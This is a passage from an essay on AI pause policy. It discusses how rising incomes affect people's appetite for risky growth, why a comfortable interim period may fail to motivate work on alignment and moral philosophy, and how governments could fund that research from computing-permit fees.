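If wider use of existing AI raised incomes by 7%, the value of a further doubling of income would fall by only about 3%, so people would be almost as tempted as before to gamble on faster growth. The 200-fold rise in Plan A would reduce that value by 88%. Higher incomes could therefore make people much more cautious in Plan A, but the gains that current evidence supports for limited AI are too small to have much effect. The formula also leaves out rivalry, which can lead rich countries to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

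People may be willing to wait without being willing to work on the hard problems. If their lives were improving, they would have less reason to break the limit, but also less reason to worry about what came after it. Stocker asked why a society that enjoyed its Long Reflection would ever want to end it.

One commenter on Dai's post thought advocates of a pause should answer the question "and then what?" by describing the life they are offering. Governments might promise, for instance, that the AI of 2031 would keep producing medical breakthroughs and eventually give everyone a middle-class American standard of living. Such a promise offers something to patients and workers, but it gives nobody a reason to study alignment or moral philosophy.

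The market is unlikely to give people a reason to work on the hard problems. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people stop investing in a human skill once they expect AI to take it over, even before it does. If students believed that superintelligence would eventually do the philosophy and the safety research, fewer of them would train for either, and there might be fewer qualified people at the end of the interim period than at the start. Governments could prevent this by funding the work directly, for example with a fixed share of the fees from computing permits. They would have to start early, because once those fees also paid for people's dividends, spending more on research would mean reducing somebody's income.
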